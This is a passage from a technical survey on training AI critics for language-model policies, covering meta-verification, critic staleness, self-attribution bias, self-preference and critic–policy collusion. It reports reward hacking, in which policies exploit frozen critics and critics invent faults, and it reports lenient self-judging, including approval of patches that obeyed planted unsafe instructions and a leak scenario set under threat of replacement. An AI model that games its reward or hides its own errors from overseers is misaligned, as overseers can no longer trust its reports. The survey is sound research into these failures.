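The table shows results with Qwen2.5-7B as both policy and critic. The comparison critic comes from CTRL, an earlier method that rewards only the revision. The main figures are the policy's final accuracy, and those in brackets are the share of first answers that the critic judged correctly.

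| Mathematics test | No critic | Revision reward only (CTRL) | Two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 45.7% | 53.9% (71.4%) | 58.4% (85.2%) |
| GSM8K | 75.7% | 81.4% (83.4%) | 87.7% (90.4%) |
| AQuA | 63.4% | 65.0% (71.7%) | 65.8% (78.1%) |

The verdicts improved much more than the final answers did, especially on AQuA, a multiple-choice test. A policy can't always fix a mistake the critic has spotted. The better verdicts didn't make the advice worse, though. When the researchers told every critic which answers were wrong, so that only the advice mattered, the two-stage critic was still ahead.

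Both stages contributed. With the smaller Qwen2.5-3B on MATH, the full method reached 48.6%, compared with 47.6% without stage one and 45.9% without stage two. Dropping the verdict reward and the drift penalty from stage two lowered verdict accuracy on AQuA from 69.9% to 61.6%, so a critic can get worse again at judging whether answers are correct once training targets helpfulness. The method doesn't need a stronger model as a teacher, but it needs a reference answer for every training question.

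### Checking that the faults exist

A mathematical proof has no final answer to check against a key, so a critic has to find the gap in the argument. For *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) had experts score proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound, with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed). They then trained a critic to list a proof's faults and predict its score. The reward for the predicted score was 1 − |predicted score − expert's score|.

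As in the bill example, the critic can earn the full reward with invented faults. The researchers' answer was *meta-verification*, a second check on whether the faults exist and justify the score. Experts graded a set of the critic's analyses, and the team used those grades to train another model, the meta-verifier. The critic's reward then became a product:

critic reward = format (1 or 0) × score accuracy × meta-verifier's grade

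Because the reward terms multiply, a critic that predicts the score perfectly but invents all its reasons gets no reward. The average grade of the critic's analyses on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its score predictions stayed as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier that gave those grades also supplied the training reward. The rise shows that the critic learned to write analyses that the meta-verifier grades highly, which does not necessarily mean that it invented fewer faults.

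Shao and colleagues also used the critic to train a policy that writes a proof and then assesses it. Without such training, the policy tended to call its own proofs correct even when the separate critic easily found flaws. Its reward, provided the format was right, combined the two tasks:

policy reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (accuracy of self-assessment × grade for its reasons)

If the critic scores a proof at 0, the policy gets no reward when its self-assessment rates the proof as perfect, and 0.24 when it identifies the failure and explains it properly. A perfect proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 1, so the policy does best by finding and fixing its mistakes before it finishes.

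The strongest evidence for the method comes from experts who marked the finished proofs. With many attempts and rounds of revision per problem, the model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. The proofs that fully solved a problem had passed all 64 of the model's own checks. On the problems it didn't fully solve, it usually identified the real faults in its proofs.

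### Critiques that the policy can use

Creative writing has no answer key or agreed standard of proof, so a developer must rely on a judge. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* compares three things the judge could assess: the gain from first draft to revision, the quality of the critique alone, and the whole process. To assess the whole process, the judge reads the instruction, both drafts and the critique. It rates whether the critique names a real weakness, whether the policy followed the critique, whether the targeted aspect improved, and whether the revision still fits the instruction. It then gives an overall score from 1 to 10, which is the critic's reward.

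In preliminary tests, a judge rated larger critics' critiques more highly, but those critiques didn't reliably lead the same policy to better revisions. Larger policies improved more with identical critiques. Advice that suits one policy may therefore be too abstract or difficult for another.

The researchers then trained 8-billion-parameter critics with each reward and had an unchanged Qwen3-8B revise the same drafts. The drafts averaged 72.33 out of 100 on WritingBench, a writing benchmark.

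| Feedback given to the policy | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Critique of a different draft | +0.55 |
| None, only a request to revise | +0.97 |
| Critique from an untrained 120-billion-parameter model | +1.49 |
| Critic rewarded for the critique's quality | +1.90 |
| Critic rewarded for the gain | +2.11 |
| Critic rewarded for the whole process | +2.78 |

About a third of the gain in the best result would have occurred without any critique. Rewarding the critic for the gain also gives it credit for that third, which may be why judging the whole process worked better. The remaining 1.8 points depend on each critique matching its draft, since shuffling the critiques between drafts eliminated the advantage.

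A critic also worked best with the policy it had trained with. The researchers trained three copies of one critic, each with a different policy, and used their critiques to make training pairs for Qwen3-8B. The copy that had trained with Qwen3-8B raised the policy's score by 3.63 points. The copies that had trained with a smaller Qwen model and a smaller Llama model raised it by 2.75 and 2.29 points, so most of the benefit carried over to a new policy.

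### A critic trained on real use

Agents at work seldom get an answer key or a grade. Users may say nothing, fix the code themselves or abandon the task. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, built a separate critic for OpenHands, an open platform for coding agents, from about 150,000 segments of real use. Each segment runs from a user's request to the agent's announcement that it has finished. As a measure of success, they used

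code survival = lines from the segment that remain in the final merged change ÷ lines the segment contributed

Only 4% of the segments had this label. To use the rest for training, the researchers had o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, mark every segment for 24 features, such as insufficient testing, misunderstood intent or a frustrated follow-up from the user. They gave o3 the record of the work and any follow-up, but did not tell it what happened to the code. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter critic to predict both the features and the outcome.

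A critic trained only on benchmark tasks, where software tests provide the labels, predicted code survival no better than guessing (AUC 0.45). The critic trained on real use reached a modest 0.69, which was enough to help choose between attempts. Wang and colleagues tested it on 148 benchmark tasks where some of eight attempts had passed and others had failed. Picking the attempt the critic rated highest succeeded 73.8% of the time, compared with 57.9% for a random pick and 63.6% for a critic trained on outcomes without the 24 features.

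The features also helped the critic judge agents built on different models. When choosing among four attempts, the outcome-only critic beat a random pick by 7.0 points with Claude Sonnet 4.5 running the agent but did 8.1 points worse than random with Claude Opus 4.5. The critic with the features beat random with both models, by 3.9 points with Sonnet and 2.6 with Opus. Results also depended on what the critic was trained to predict. A version trained to predict the exact share of surviving code, rather than just whether all of it survived, did worse than random at picking among eight attempts.

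The critic helped much less when used to select training data. Fine-tuning a coding model on segments that the critic rated highly raised its success rate on 500 tasks from 46.6% to 47.8%, a difference of six tasks. Fine-tuning on the same number of segments whose code had fully survived raised the rate to 50.4%. Where real outcomes were available, filtering by them worked better than filtering by the critic's ratings. None of these tests trained a policy to raise the critic's score, so they don't show how reliable the critic would be as a reward.

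### How a critic goes stale

The policy in Critique-RL never changed, so its critic kept seeing the same kinds of mistakes. A policy in training stops making some mistakes and starts making others, so a fixed critic's feedback can become outdated. In *No More Stale Feedback*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call this *critic staleness* and propose ECHO, which updates the policy and critic together. The policy makes an attempt, and the environment scores it. The critic then writes eight critiques of the attempt, the policy makes one new attempt for each critique, and both models learn from the new scores. Like ICRL, ECHO rewards a critique for the improvement that follows, but its critic is a separate model from the policy.

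The critic's reward gives extra weight to improvements near the top of the scale:

critic reward = ln[(1 − first score + 0.1) ÷ (1 − new score + 0.1)]

A critique that raises the score from 0.10 to 0.15 earns a reward of about 0.05, while one that raises it from 0.90 to 0.95 earns about 0.29. Some of this difference disappears in training because GRPO compares critiques of the same first attempt and rescales their rewards. If a group's new scores take only two values, the advantages are the same with or without the logarithm. With more varied scores, the formula still favours critiques that lead to near-perfect attempts. Replacing it with the plain difference in scores lowered performance by 3.3 points on an online shopping task and 4.3 on simulated science experiments.

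To test for staleness, Li and colleagues froze the critic and left everything else in place. These are the scores with Qwen3-4B:

| Task | GRPO without a critic | Frozen critic | Learning critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shop | 82.4 | 83.6 | 90.0 |
| Household tasks | 87.5 | 85.8 | 91.3 |
| Science experiments | 79.1 | 68.6 | 82.9 |
| Multi-step search | 33.3 | 40.3 | 47.3 |

The frozen critic always did worse than the learning one, and on two of the four tasks it did worse than no critic. With the larger Qwen2.5-7B, it fell below plain GRPO only on the science experiments. But a critic frozen for the whole run also gets no training on these tasks, so we can't tell from the table alone how much of the loss comes from not keeping up with the policy and how much from the missing training.

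The training curves are more direct evidence of staleness. In the online shop, the run with the frozen critic did well early on but then slowed, and the run with the learning critic overtook it. The learning critic's advice also changed as one would expect, since an agent that doesn't yet know how to use the shop needs different help from one that buys the right shirt in the wrong size. Fine-grained critiques, which pinpoint a particular error, rose from 13% of the total early in training to 42% late, while general guidance fell from 62% to 9%.

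ECHO gives its critic the environment's score before the critic writes its critique, and instructs it to treat the score as final. Because the critic never has to decide whether an attempt succeeded, the method trains helpfulness but not discriminability. Such a critic would be little help to an agent that has to work out for itself whether it has finished.

In creative writing, the gain from a changing critic was smaller. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* compares training the critic and then the policy in one long round with alternating between them over three shorter rounds, using the same total amount of data. The final writing score was 76.72 with alternation and 75.96 without it. Human raters preferred the alternating version's writing on 36 of 50 prompts and the other version's on five. But alternating also gave the policy fresh examples of its own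 drafts in each round, so the critic's adaptation may account for only part of the improvement.

Written criteria can become outdated even when no weights change. In *When the Critic Falls Behind*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) improved agents by rewriting the *harness*, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control code around a fixed model. A rubric of common weaknesses guided each rewrite. A judge that wasn't shown whether a task had succeeded checked each criterion against the record of the agent's work. The system then kept the criteria that best separated current failures from successes and set aside those describing failures that no longer occurred.

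The agent's average success on unseen tasks rose from 44.2% to 53.7% with the evolving rubric, but only to 45.8% with no rubric and 44.4% with the initial rubric fixed throughout. Chen and colleagues conclude that outdated criteria can steer the rewriting towards problems that no longer matter. However, the fixed rubric did better than no rubric in information retrieval, software engineering and mathematics. It did much worse in office work (34% against 44%) and code implementation (57% against 65%).

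### What training does to a frozen score

A stale critic gives poor advice, and if a frozen critic also supplies the reward, the policy can learn to exploit its errors. Han, Hu and Liu (2026) show an extreme case in *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models*. They trained a model on Game24, a puzzle in which the player must combine four numbers to make 24. The model produces all parts of an answer together by gradually removing noise, instead of writing one token at a time.

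The critic in this experiment is a value head, a small network attached to a copy of the language model. It outputs a single number, the estimated log-odds that the finished answer will be correct, rather than a written critique. This is a critic in the classical sense, but here training adjusts the policy directly to raise the estimate, so an error in the estimate changes what the policy learns to do.

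With the critic frozen, its average value after 250 updates was about 3, which corresponds to a 95% chance of success, but the true success rate on the same batch was 78%. By update 1,500, the average value had risen above 80, which amounts to complete certainty, and the success rate had fallen to 0%. On held-out puzzles, accuracy peaked at 49.3% and ended at 0.5%. Training the critic on more examples before freezing it didn't prevent the collapse.

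Han and colleagues refitted the value head after each policy update. They had the current policy solve new puzzles, checked the answers with a program, and adjusted the value head to match the results. With this refitting, accuracy peaked at 58.2% and ended at 57.5%.

However, refitting the critic didn't prevent a collapse when the researchers skipped the initial fine-tuning of the network beneath the value head. Accuracy rose to 51.7% and then dropped to 13.4%. Updating that whole network during training, and not just the head, didn't improve results either, with accuracy peaking at only 49.7%.

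A policy that learns from sampled attempts gets less precise information about how to raise the critic's score, so it may find a critic's errors more slowly than this one did. The puzzles are also far simpler than most agent work. But the frozen critic's score rose throughout the collapse, which shows why a developer can't rely on a rising score from such a critic.

### Fixed weights, fresh critiques

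A critic with fixed weights can still give new feedback as the policy changes. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), an unchanged weak model critiques a stronger model's current answers in every round of training. The strong model revises its answer using each critique. The researchers keep a critique only if the revision is correct and a separate check finds the critique relevant and useful. The strong model then learns to answer without the critique as it would have with it. Jin and colleagues report that the strong model kept improving over successive rounds.

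Their tests without training suggest why a weak critic can be enough. Qwen3-1.7B solved 40% of a set of competition problems. Qwen3-8B solved 71.7% on its own and 75% with the smaller model's critiques. The critic only needed to point out something worth checking, such as a missing condition, which it could do without solving the problem.

Bad critiques reduced the benefit. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the strong model alone had a pass@16 of 83.8%, and critiques of its own answers raised this to 90.4%. When the researchers reused a critique that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, pass@16 was 83.3%. On an instruction-following test, however, the model scored 88.0% with such harmful critiques, compared with 77.8% alone and 90.8% with ordinary critiques. Much of the gain on that test may therefore come from having a second try.

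This approach avoids the danger in the Game24 experiment because the fixed critic never sets the reward. Its suggestions enter training only if they pass a check on the outcome. A frozen critic is a reasonable choice here as long as its suggestions still help. If a critic's score is the reward, the developer needs to compare that score regularly with real outcomes and refit the critic when the two diverge.

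### Where the new labels come from

Each refit of the critic requires labels for the policy's latest outputs. Han and colleagues could generate them easily because a program can check a Game24 answer. ECHO relies on the environment's score for both critic and policy, and Li and colleagues warn that if this score is biased, both may pick up that bias. When critic and policy share weights, updating the policy also changes the critic, even without new evidence, which can lead to collapse.

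Shao and colleagues first had human experts label proofs, then gradually automated the labelling. The critic analyses each new proof many times, and several meta-verifications check every fault it reports. If these checks confirm enough of the analyses that give the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If they confirm no faults, the proof is labelled correct. The remaining proofs are sent to experts or discarded.

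In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and its labels agreed well with expert judgement in quality checks. Repeated checking makes the critic more likely to find a careless slip or a subtle gap, because it may catch on its tenth reading what it missed on the first. But repetition doesn't help with an error the critic can't recognise. A proof with such an error enters the training data with a perfect score, and the next critic learns to accept others like it.

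## How well do models judge their own work?

Language models miss many of their own mistakes even before any training that rewards leniency. How many they miss depends on the task and on whether they can test the work. They also miss more when they critique the work in the same conversation that produced it.

### The early dispute

In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 drafted, criticised and revised their own answers on seven tasks. Scores rose by about 20 points on average. When ChatGPT had to write a sentence containing 20 to 30 given words, for example, its score rose from 44 to 67. But on school mathematics no model gained more than 0.2 points, because the critiques rarely found anything wrong. For 94% of the mathematics answers, ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good".

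In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to review their reasoning and answer again, without telling them whether the first answer was right. After two rounds, GPT-4's accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 95.5% to 89.0%. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.9% to 74.7% on the same test, and from 75.8% to 41.8% on multiple-choice questions about common sense. When GPT-3.5 changed a mathematics answer, it was more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than to correct a mistake.

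Earlier studies had reported large gains on the same tests, but they used the answer key to stop the loop as soon as an answer was right. With the key, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on the common-sense questions. Guessing without any critique would produce most of that gain. Each question has five options, so a model that is told its answer is wrong and guesses twice among the other four will find the right one half the time. This would raise the score to about 88%.

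Huang and colleagues also questioned Self-Refine's gain on the sentence-writing task, because its feedback prompt described the task more fully than the original instruction did. When they put the fuller description in the original instruction, the first draft scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

In both studies, models working on mathematics could often use a correct verdict on their answers but couldn't supply one themselves. Madaan and colleagues found that the gain in mathematics grew to more than five points if an outside source identified the wrong answers.

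### What agents catch when they can run checks

An agent at a command line can check its work by running a program and looking at the output, instead of relying on rereading it. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, measured how much this helps. They ran ten models three times each on 89 command-line tasks and found the point in each record where the agent first had a complete solution. They then rebuilt that solution in a fresh environment and ran the official tests on it, which showed whether it was right when the agent began to check it.

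The agents checked their work in 99.5% of cases, although their basic instructions didn't tell them to. When a check showed an error, the solution was wrong 93% of the time. But the checks exposed only 61% of the wrong solutions, and the agents fixed only about half of the exposed errors.

| Model | First solution right | Wrong solutions exposed | "No error" results that were right | Exposed errors repaired | Final solution right |
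|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 50% | 64% | 75% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49% | 58% | 67% | 71% | 78% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12% | 70% | 30% | 24% | 27% |
| Average of all ten | 32% | 61% | 52% | 49% | 57% |

GPT-5.5 caught a smaller share of its own wrong solutions than the much weaker Qwen3.5-9B did, probably because a strong model's remaining mistakes are harder to find. A solution that passes GPT-5.5's checks is still more likely to be correct than one that passes Qwen3.5-9B's, but only because more of GPT-5.5's solutions are correct before checking. If only 12% of them were correct and its checks worked as before, a solution that passed would be correct only about 20% of the time.

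These figures depend on language models that read the records and classified each check. On 20 records that people had reviewed, the three classifiers got all the labels right 77% to 87% of the time. They also counted an error as exposed if the output showed it, even if the agent didn't notice, so the agent may have overlooked some of the errors it left unrepaired.

When a model can't check its answer by running a program, it can solve the problem again and see whether the two answers agree. This agreement is less informative for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in the same models across five benchmarks. In all ten comparisons, two independent wrong answers were more likely to match with reasoning on. A higher probability assigned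 by the model to its answer also sometimes predicted a right answer with reasoning off but a wrong one with reasoning on. This is a problem for any method that uses that probability as a self-score, as the simplest version of sharpening does.

### Judging in the same conversation

Developers often run a critic by asking the agent a follow-up question, such as whether the patch it has just written is safe to merge. This is easy to build and takes little extra compute, since the model has already processed the conversation. But *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins et al., 2026) found that this setup makes the critic more lenient. The paper defines *self-attribution bias* as a model's tendency to judge an action as more correct or less risky when the conversation presents it as the model's own.

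One study tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and varied where in the conversation each model judged an action. In the baseline, the model saw the action in a fresh context, as part of a user's message. In the other conditions, it judged the action either in the response that produced it or in answer to a follow-up question.

Two of their four main datasets involved code. In one, models wrote patches for real software issues, and the projects' own tests determined which patches worked. In the other, the researchers planted comments in the code telling the model to do something unsafe, and kept only the patches in which it obeyed. The remaining two datasets involved tools. In one, a model managed company email while under threat of replacement and could leak confidential documents. The other consisted of 200 prewritten situations, half of them phishing or scam emails.

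On code correctness, the critic's AUC was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 after a follow-up question and 0.89 in the same response. A failing patch therefore outscored a passing one in about 1% of random pairs in a fresh context, and in about 8% and 11% in the other two conditions. Outside a fresh context, ratings rose more for failing patches than for passing ones, which shrinks the difference in ratings that GRPO learns from.

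The effect on safety judgements could be even larger. In one setting, a critic was five times as likely to approve a patch that had followed a planted instruction. In the email simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a document leak 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Reversals in the other direction also happened, but five to ten times less often.

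Telling the model that it had written the patch made little difference. In a fresh context, average ratings usually stayed within half a point out of 10 whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody as the author. Where the patch appeared in the conversation mattered more, mostly when the critic had actually written it. With patches from another model, AUC stayed at 0.99 in every position, so testing a critic on a fixed set of patches can make it look more reliable than it will be on its own work.

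Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before it judged the unsafe code, and found that longer reasoning didn't consistently reduce the bias either. The bias didn't appear for every combination of model and task, and it was weaker in question answering. All the tests used short, simple interactions, so they don't show how strong the bias is after hundreds of steps.

Copying the work into a fresh context, as Anthropic recommends for Claude Code, can help, but it doesn't remove the blind spots that come with shared weights. *Verification Mirage* (2026) describes a test in which six models checked answers to questions about medical images. For all six, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were higher when the answer was the model's own, by a factor of 2.3 to 8.5, after adjusting for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each model's errors were. At those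 odds, a checker that accepts 30% of other models' wrong answers would accept between 50% and 79% of its own.

This may be partly because a model's mistakes are, almost by definition, answers it found plausible. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), researchers showed a model wrong answers it hadn't produced. The model changed the answer 99% of the time when it had nothing to do with the question, but only 75% of the time when it was hard to tell from the right one.

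### Self-preference

Self-attribution bias concerns how a model judges the same piece of work when it appears in different places. *Self-preference* is a model's tendency to choose its own work over someone else's. It is hard to measure because a good model may pick its own answer on merit.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, dealt with this by comparing answers of about equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 everyday prompts, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers out of 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Each of the 20 models then judged pairs that included its own answer, seeing every pair in both orders. The measure is

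self-preference = share of pairs in which the judge picks its own answer both times − share of pairs from other models in which it picks a preselected answer both times

Subtracting the second share allows for judges whose choice depends on the order of the answers. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, picked its own answer both times in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%, a self-preference of +0.31. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in only 19%, against 42%, a self-preference of −0.23. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral.

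Models that judged quality well could still be biased. Thirteen models could tell a clearly better answer from a worse one at least 80% of the time. Of these, six favoured their own answers by a clear margin, four favoured other models' answers, and three were roughly neutral. These results assume that the paired answers were equal in quality, but the two models that scored them agreed only moderately (a rank correlation of 0.66), so some apparent self-preference may reflect differences in quality that they missed.

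Yang and colleagues reduced models' bias toward their own work by having the judge choose a winner separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then taking the majority result. This cut the bias by an average of 31.5% across four models that strongly favoured their own work, though LongCat accounted for more than half of the reduction. Asking the judge for an explanation before its verdict sometimes increased the bias slightly.

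If a self-critique loop compares only the policy's own attempts, a general preference for the model's own work doesn't affect the result, because it applies to every attempt equally. It matters when the critic compares the policy's output with another model's, for example to make preference pairs. A preference for a particular style is harder to avoid, since even among the policy's own attempts, some will be closer to that style than others. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) reports that an answer's style and the data used in the later stages of a judge's training both influence self-preference.

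### The self-correction blind spot

A model can also fail to correct a mistake as it writes, without anyone asking for a verdict. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, then let the model continue. The measure is

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

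A model's blind spot is the relative drop in how often it reaches the right answer when an error is in its own reply rather than in the user's message. For example, a drop from 80% to 28% is a blind spot of 65%. The average for 14 open non-reasoning models was 64.5%. The models had the knowledge to correct these errors, since they did so when the errors came from a user.

Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. The typical answer in commonly used instruction-following examples contains no word such as "wait" or "however" that signals a change of course. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Reasoning models, whose training data is full of such words, had little or no blind spot. With reasoning off, Qwen3-32B recovered from only 4.5% of the errors in its own replies, but from 79.3% when "Wait" followed the error. With reasoning on, it recovered from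 89.4%.

Tests with planted errors make models' failure to correct their own errors look easier to fix than it is. Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them to the models as a user's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, and may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest.

### Fixed rules against a same-model critic

An agent can break a rule even when it completes its task, for example by overwriting a file without reading it first. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained agents with penalties for such steps. They compared two sources of penalties, a program that checks each action against fixed rules and a critic that is the same model as the policy.

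The critic could detect violations that were obvious from the action itself, but it missed nearly all those that depended on earlier steps, such as the unread file, even when its instructions included the rules. Larger critics did no better. The program only has to keep a list of the files the agent has opened, while the critic has to detect that something is missing from a long record.

In a set of customer-service tasks, the critic flagged every violation that the program found, and 94% of its flags were correct. Li and Shi used it to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The model failed every attempt at first, so it could learn only from the critic's penalties.

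| Source of the penalties | Violations per attempt | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 0.38 | 33% |
| Critic that changes with the policy | 0.94 | 0% |
| Frozen critic | 0.93 | 0% |

The figures are averages over three runs. With fixed rules, the success rate had a standard deviation of 47 points, consistent with one complete success and two failures. The runs with critics all did poorly. Because the frozen critic did as badly as the changing one, Li and Shi attribute the poor results to the roughly 6% of flags that the critics raised on sound actions. They call this the critic's false-positive rate, where a false positive is sound work that the critic flags, not wrong work that it accepts.

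A simplified example shows one way that so few false alarms could spoil the training. Suppose that 99% of attempts break the same rule, none completes the task, and an attempt loses one point for each violation. If the critic penalises every attempt correctly, the policy learns only from groups that contain an attempt that follows the rule, which is about 8% of groups of eight. If the critic also raises a false alarm in 6% of attempts, about 39% of groups will contain at least one false alarm, so false differences between attempts will be about five times as common as true ones.

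If all eight attempts in a group break the rule and one is also wrongly penalised for a harmless action, that attempt scores −2 and the others −1. GRPO turns these scores into advantages of about −2.65 and +0.38. The policy learns to avoid the harmless action, and if the advantage applies to the whole attempt, it also becomes more likely to repeat the violations in the other seven. RLVP attaches each penalty to a single action, which should limit the second effect, but the harmless action is still penalised.

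A critic tends to repeat its mistakes, so its false alarms are less likely than random ones to cancel out over many groups. If it keeps flagging a step that the agent needs, such as looking up a customer's record, training may remove that step. Adding the same share of false alarms to the fixed rules would test this explanation.

A much less accurate critic, such as the one in MISE, can still be useful when it isn't the only source of reward. The MISE agent also earned points from the cooking game and already succeeded at some of the tasks.

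Li and Shi also tried the critic on airline customer service, where success depends largely on understanding what the customer wants. They had it predict which conversations had failed even though the agent broke no rule. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of failures found, was 0.63, compared with 0.23 for the fixed rules. But when they used the same critiques to supply the reward for training a 4-billion-parameter model, the model's task score fell from 0.01 to 0 over 20 rounds. Training on the outcome alone raised the score from 0.09 to 0.50, and training with the rules raised it from 0.10 to 0.35.

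Their explanation is that the policy learned to exploit the critic, which can't happen when the critic only reads finished conversations. The scores fit that explanation, but they would look much the same if the critic's reward had taught the policy nothing useful.

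## How do a critic and a policy come to collude?

In critic–policy collusion, the reward stays high while the quality of the work stalls or falls. It results from optimisation and can happen whenever something besides better work also raises the reward. It requires no intent or communication, unlike deliberate coordination between agents, such as two models agreeing to hide a mistake from their overseers.

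### Two ways to raise the reward

If a critic's verdict is worth 1 for a yes and 0 for a no, the mean reward is the share of outputs that it accepts:

mean reward = c × T + (1 − c) × F

Suppose a policy gets 30% of answers right, and its critic accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the critic accepts 27 right ones and 14 wrong ones, so if each accepted answer earns a reward of 1, the mean reward is 0.41. If the policy improves until 40% of its answers are right, the mean reward rises to 0.48. If the policy stays the same but the critic starts accepting 40% of wrong answers, the mean reward rises to 0.55. A developer who looks only at the reward would prefer the second change, even though it doesn't improve any answers.

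At the starting point, one more percentage point of correct answers raises the reward by T − F, or 0.7 points, and a one-point rise in the critic's false-positive rate raises it by 1 − c, also 0.7 points. If the policy already got 80% of answers right, the same rise in the false-positive rate would add only 0.2 points. A lenient critic therefore raises the reward most on hard tasks, where the policy learns least from a sparse reward and a developer has most reason to use a critic.

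A lenient critic also reduces the reward the policy gains by improving. Once the false-positive rate has reached 0.4, a one-percentage-point increase in correct answers raises the reward by only half a percentage point. If the critic accepts everything, the reward is 1 whatever the policy writes.

### Where the leniency comes from

Dash and colleagues had developed a checklist reward for separate critics. They then used it to study this problem in a single model that both wrote and judged the responses. They name two causes of the model's growing leniency, *correlated priors* and *gradient coupling*.

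Correlated priors are inclinations that the critic shares with the policy. They make the critic most likely to overrate the responses that the policy is most likely to produce. This can raise the false-positive rate even if the critic never changes. Suppose a critic accepts 5% of careless mistakes, but 80% of mistakes that come from a misunderstanding it shares with the policy. If four in five wrong answers are careless, its false-positive rate is 20%. Training removes the careless mistakes, which score badly, and keeps the shared ones. Once shared mistakes make up 47% of the wrong answers, the rate is 40%. A test on a fixed set of answers would show no change in the critic, which is why Dash and colleagues argue that a critic has to be accurate on the current policy's outputs.

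Gradient coupling arises only when critic and policy share weights. The weights then affect the mean reward in two ways:

change in mean reward = effect of the weights on which answers the model writes + effect of the weights on the scores it gives those answers

An update to the policy can raise the reward only through the first term if the critic is separate, but through either term if the policy and critic share weights. Dash and colleagues point out that nothing in ordinary policy optimisation favours better answers over higher scores.

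The algorithm determines how directly training optimises for higher scores. GRPO treats each score as a constant. It makes high-scoring answers more likely but doesn't calculate how changing the weights would change the score, so the second term is missing from the update. The critic can then become more lenient only as a side effect of sharing weights with the policy, though the reward doesn't counteract this. For example, an update that makes the model more likely to write a confident wrong answer may also make it more likely to write "yes" when asked whether that answer is right.

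Training directly rewards leniency if the text it reinforces includes the verdict. Suppose the coding agent repairs the bill function, ends the same response with "all requirements met", and earns its reward for that sentence. GRPO then makes the sentence more likely along with the code. Training can also directly reward leniency when it calculates how each weight affects the critic's score and adjusts the weights to raise it. Han and colleagues did this for the policy in their Game24 experiment. If the same update had included the critic's weights, it could have raised the score by changing the critic.

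### Always-yes collapse

Dash and colleagues trained Command R7B on its own verdicts, with no safeguards, and let the critic change along with the policy. Over 400 steps, the model's score on the instruction-following test IFEval fell from 73.9% to 55.1%, while the reward it gave itself rose. They call this failure *always-yes collapse*, in which the critic comes to mark almost every checklist item "yes", whether or not the response meets it.

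When the critic was a frozen copy of the same starting model, the policy's score stayed about where it began for 200 steps. The model's initial judgement therefore did no harm while it stayed fixed. But the run that collapsed was twice as long, so the extra steps may explain some of the difference.

A critic that accepts everything should stop training rather than make the policy worse, since equal rewards give every attempt an advantage of zero. The damage probably happens earlier, when the critic accepts nearly everything. A group of attempts may then contain a single stray rejection, and GRPO penalises the rejected attempt heavily, just as it magnifies a rare false alarm. Dash and colleagues also trained without a penalty for drifting from a reference copy, so nothing pulled the policy back after many such updates.

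### What holds the critic in place

To prevent the collapse, Dash and colleagues trained the model as a critic at the same time as they trained it as a policy:

objective = reward for responses + a × reward for correct verdicts − b × yes votes on failed responses

The numbers a and b set how much each part counts. Some of the correct verdicts come from labelled examples, each of which pairs a response and one checklist item with a known answer. These examples are an anchor because their labels don't depend on the current model's judgments.

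But a fixed set of examples becomes outdated as the policy changes, so the researchers added *replay*, which trains the critic on the policy's recent responses. These responses have no outside labels, so the critic's own votes are used to label them. A requirement counts as met if at least 75% of the votes are yes (six of eight) and as unmet if no more than 37.5% are (three of eight). Anything in between is left out. Replay shows the critic the mistakes the policy makes now, but it can't correct an error that the critic makes consistently, because an unmet requirement that gets six yes votes out of eight becomes a training example of a met one.

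Repeated voting also makes the reward for responses less noisy, since a single verdict may go either way on a borderline item.

The last part of the objective is a penalty that makes yes votes less likely on responses that failed at least one item. Suppose a response to the earlier Paris instruction breaks only the ban on the word "travel", and the critic gives the three items eight, eight and two yes votes. The penalty is meant to discourage the two yes votes on the broken requirement. But as stated, it applies to every item with at least one yes vote in a failed response, so it also discourages the 16 correct votes. Too large a penalty could therefore teach the critic to reject good work.

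| Training | Steps | IFEval score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 73.9% |
| Self-judging without safeguards | 400 | 55.1% |
| Labelled examples, three votes, larger penalty (b = 0.5) | 100 | 74.8% |
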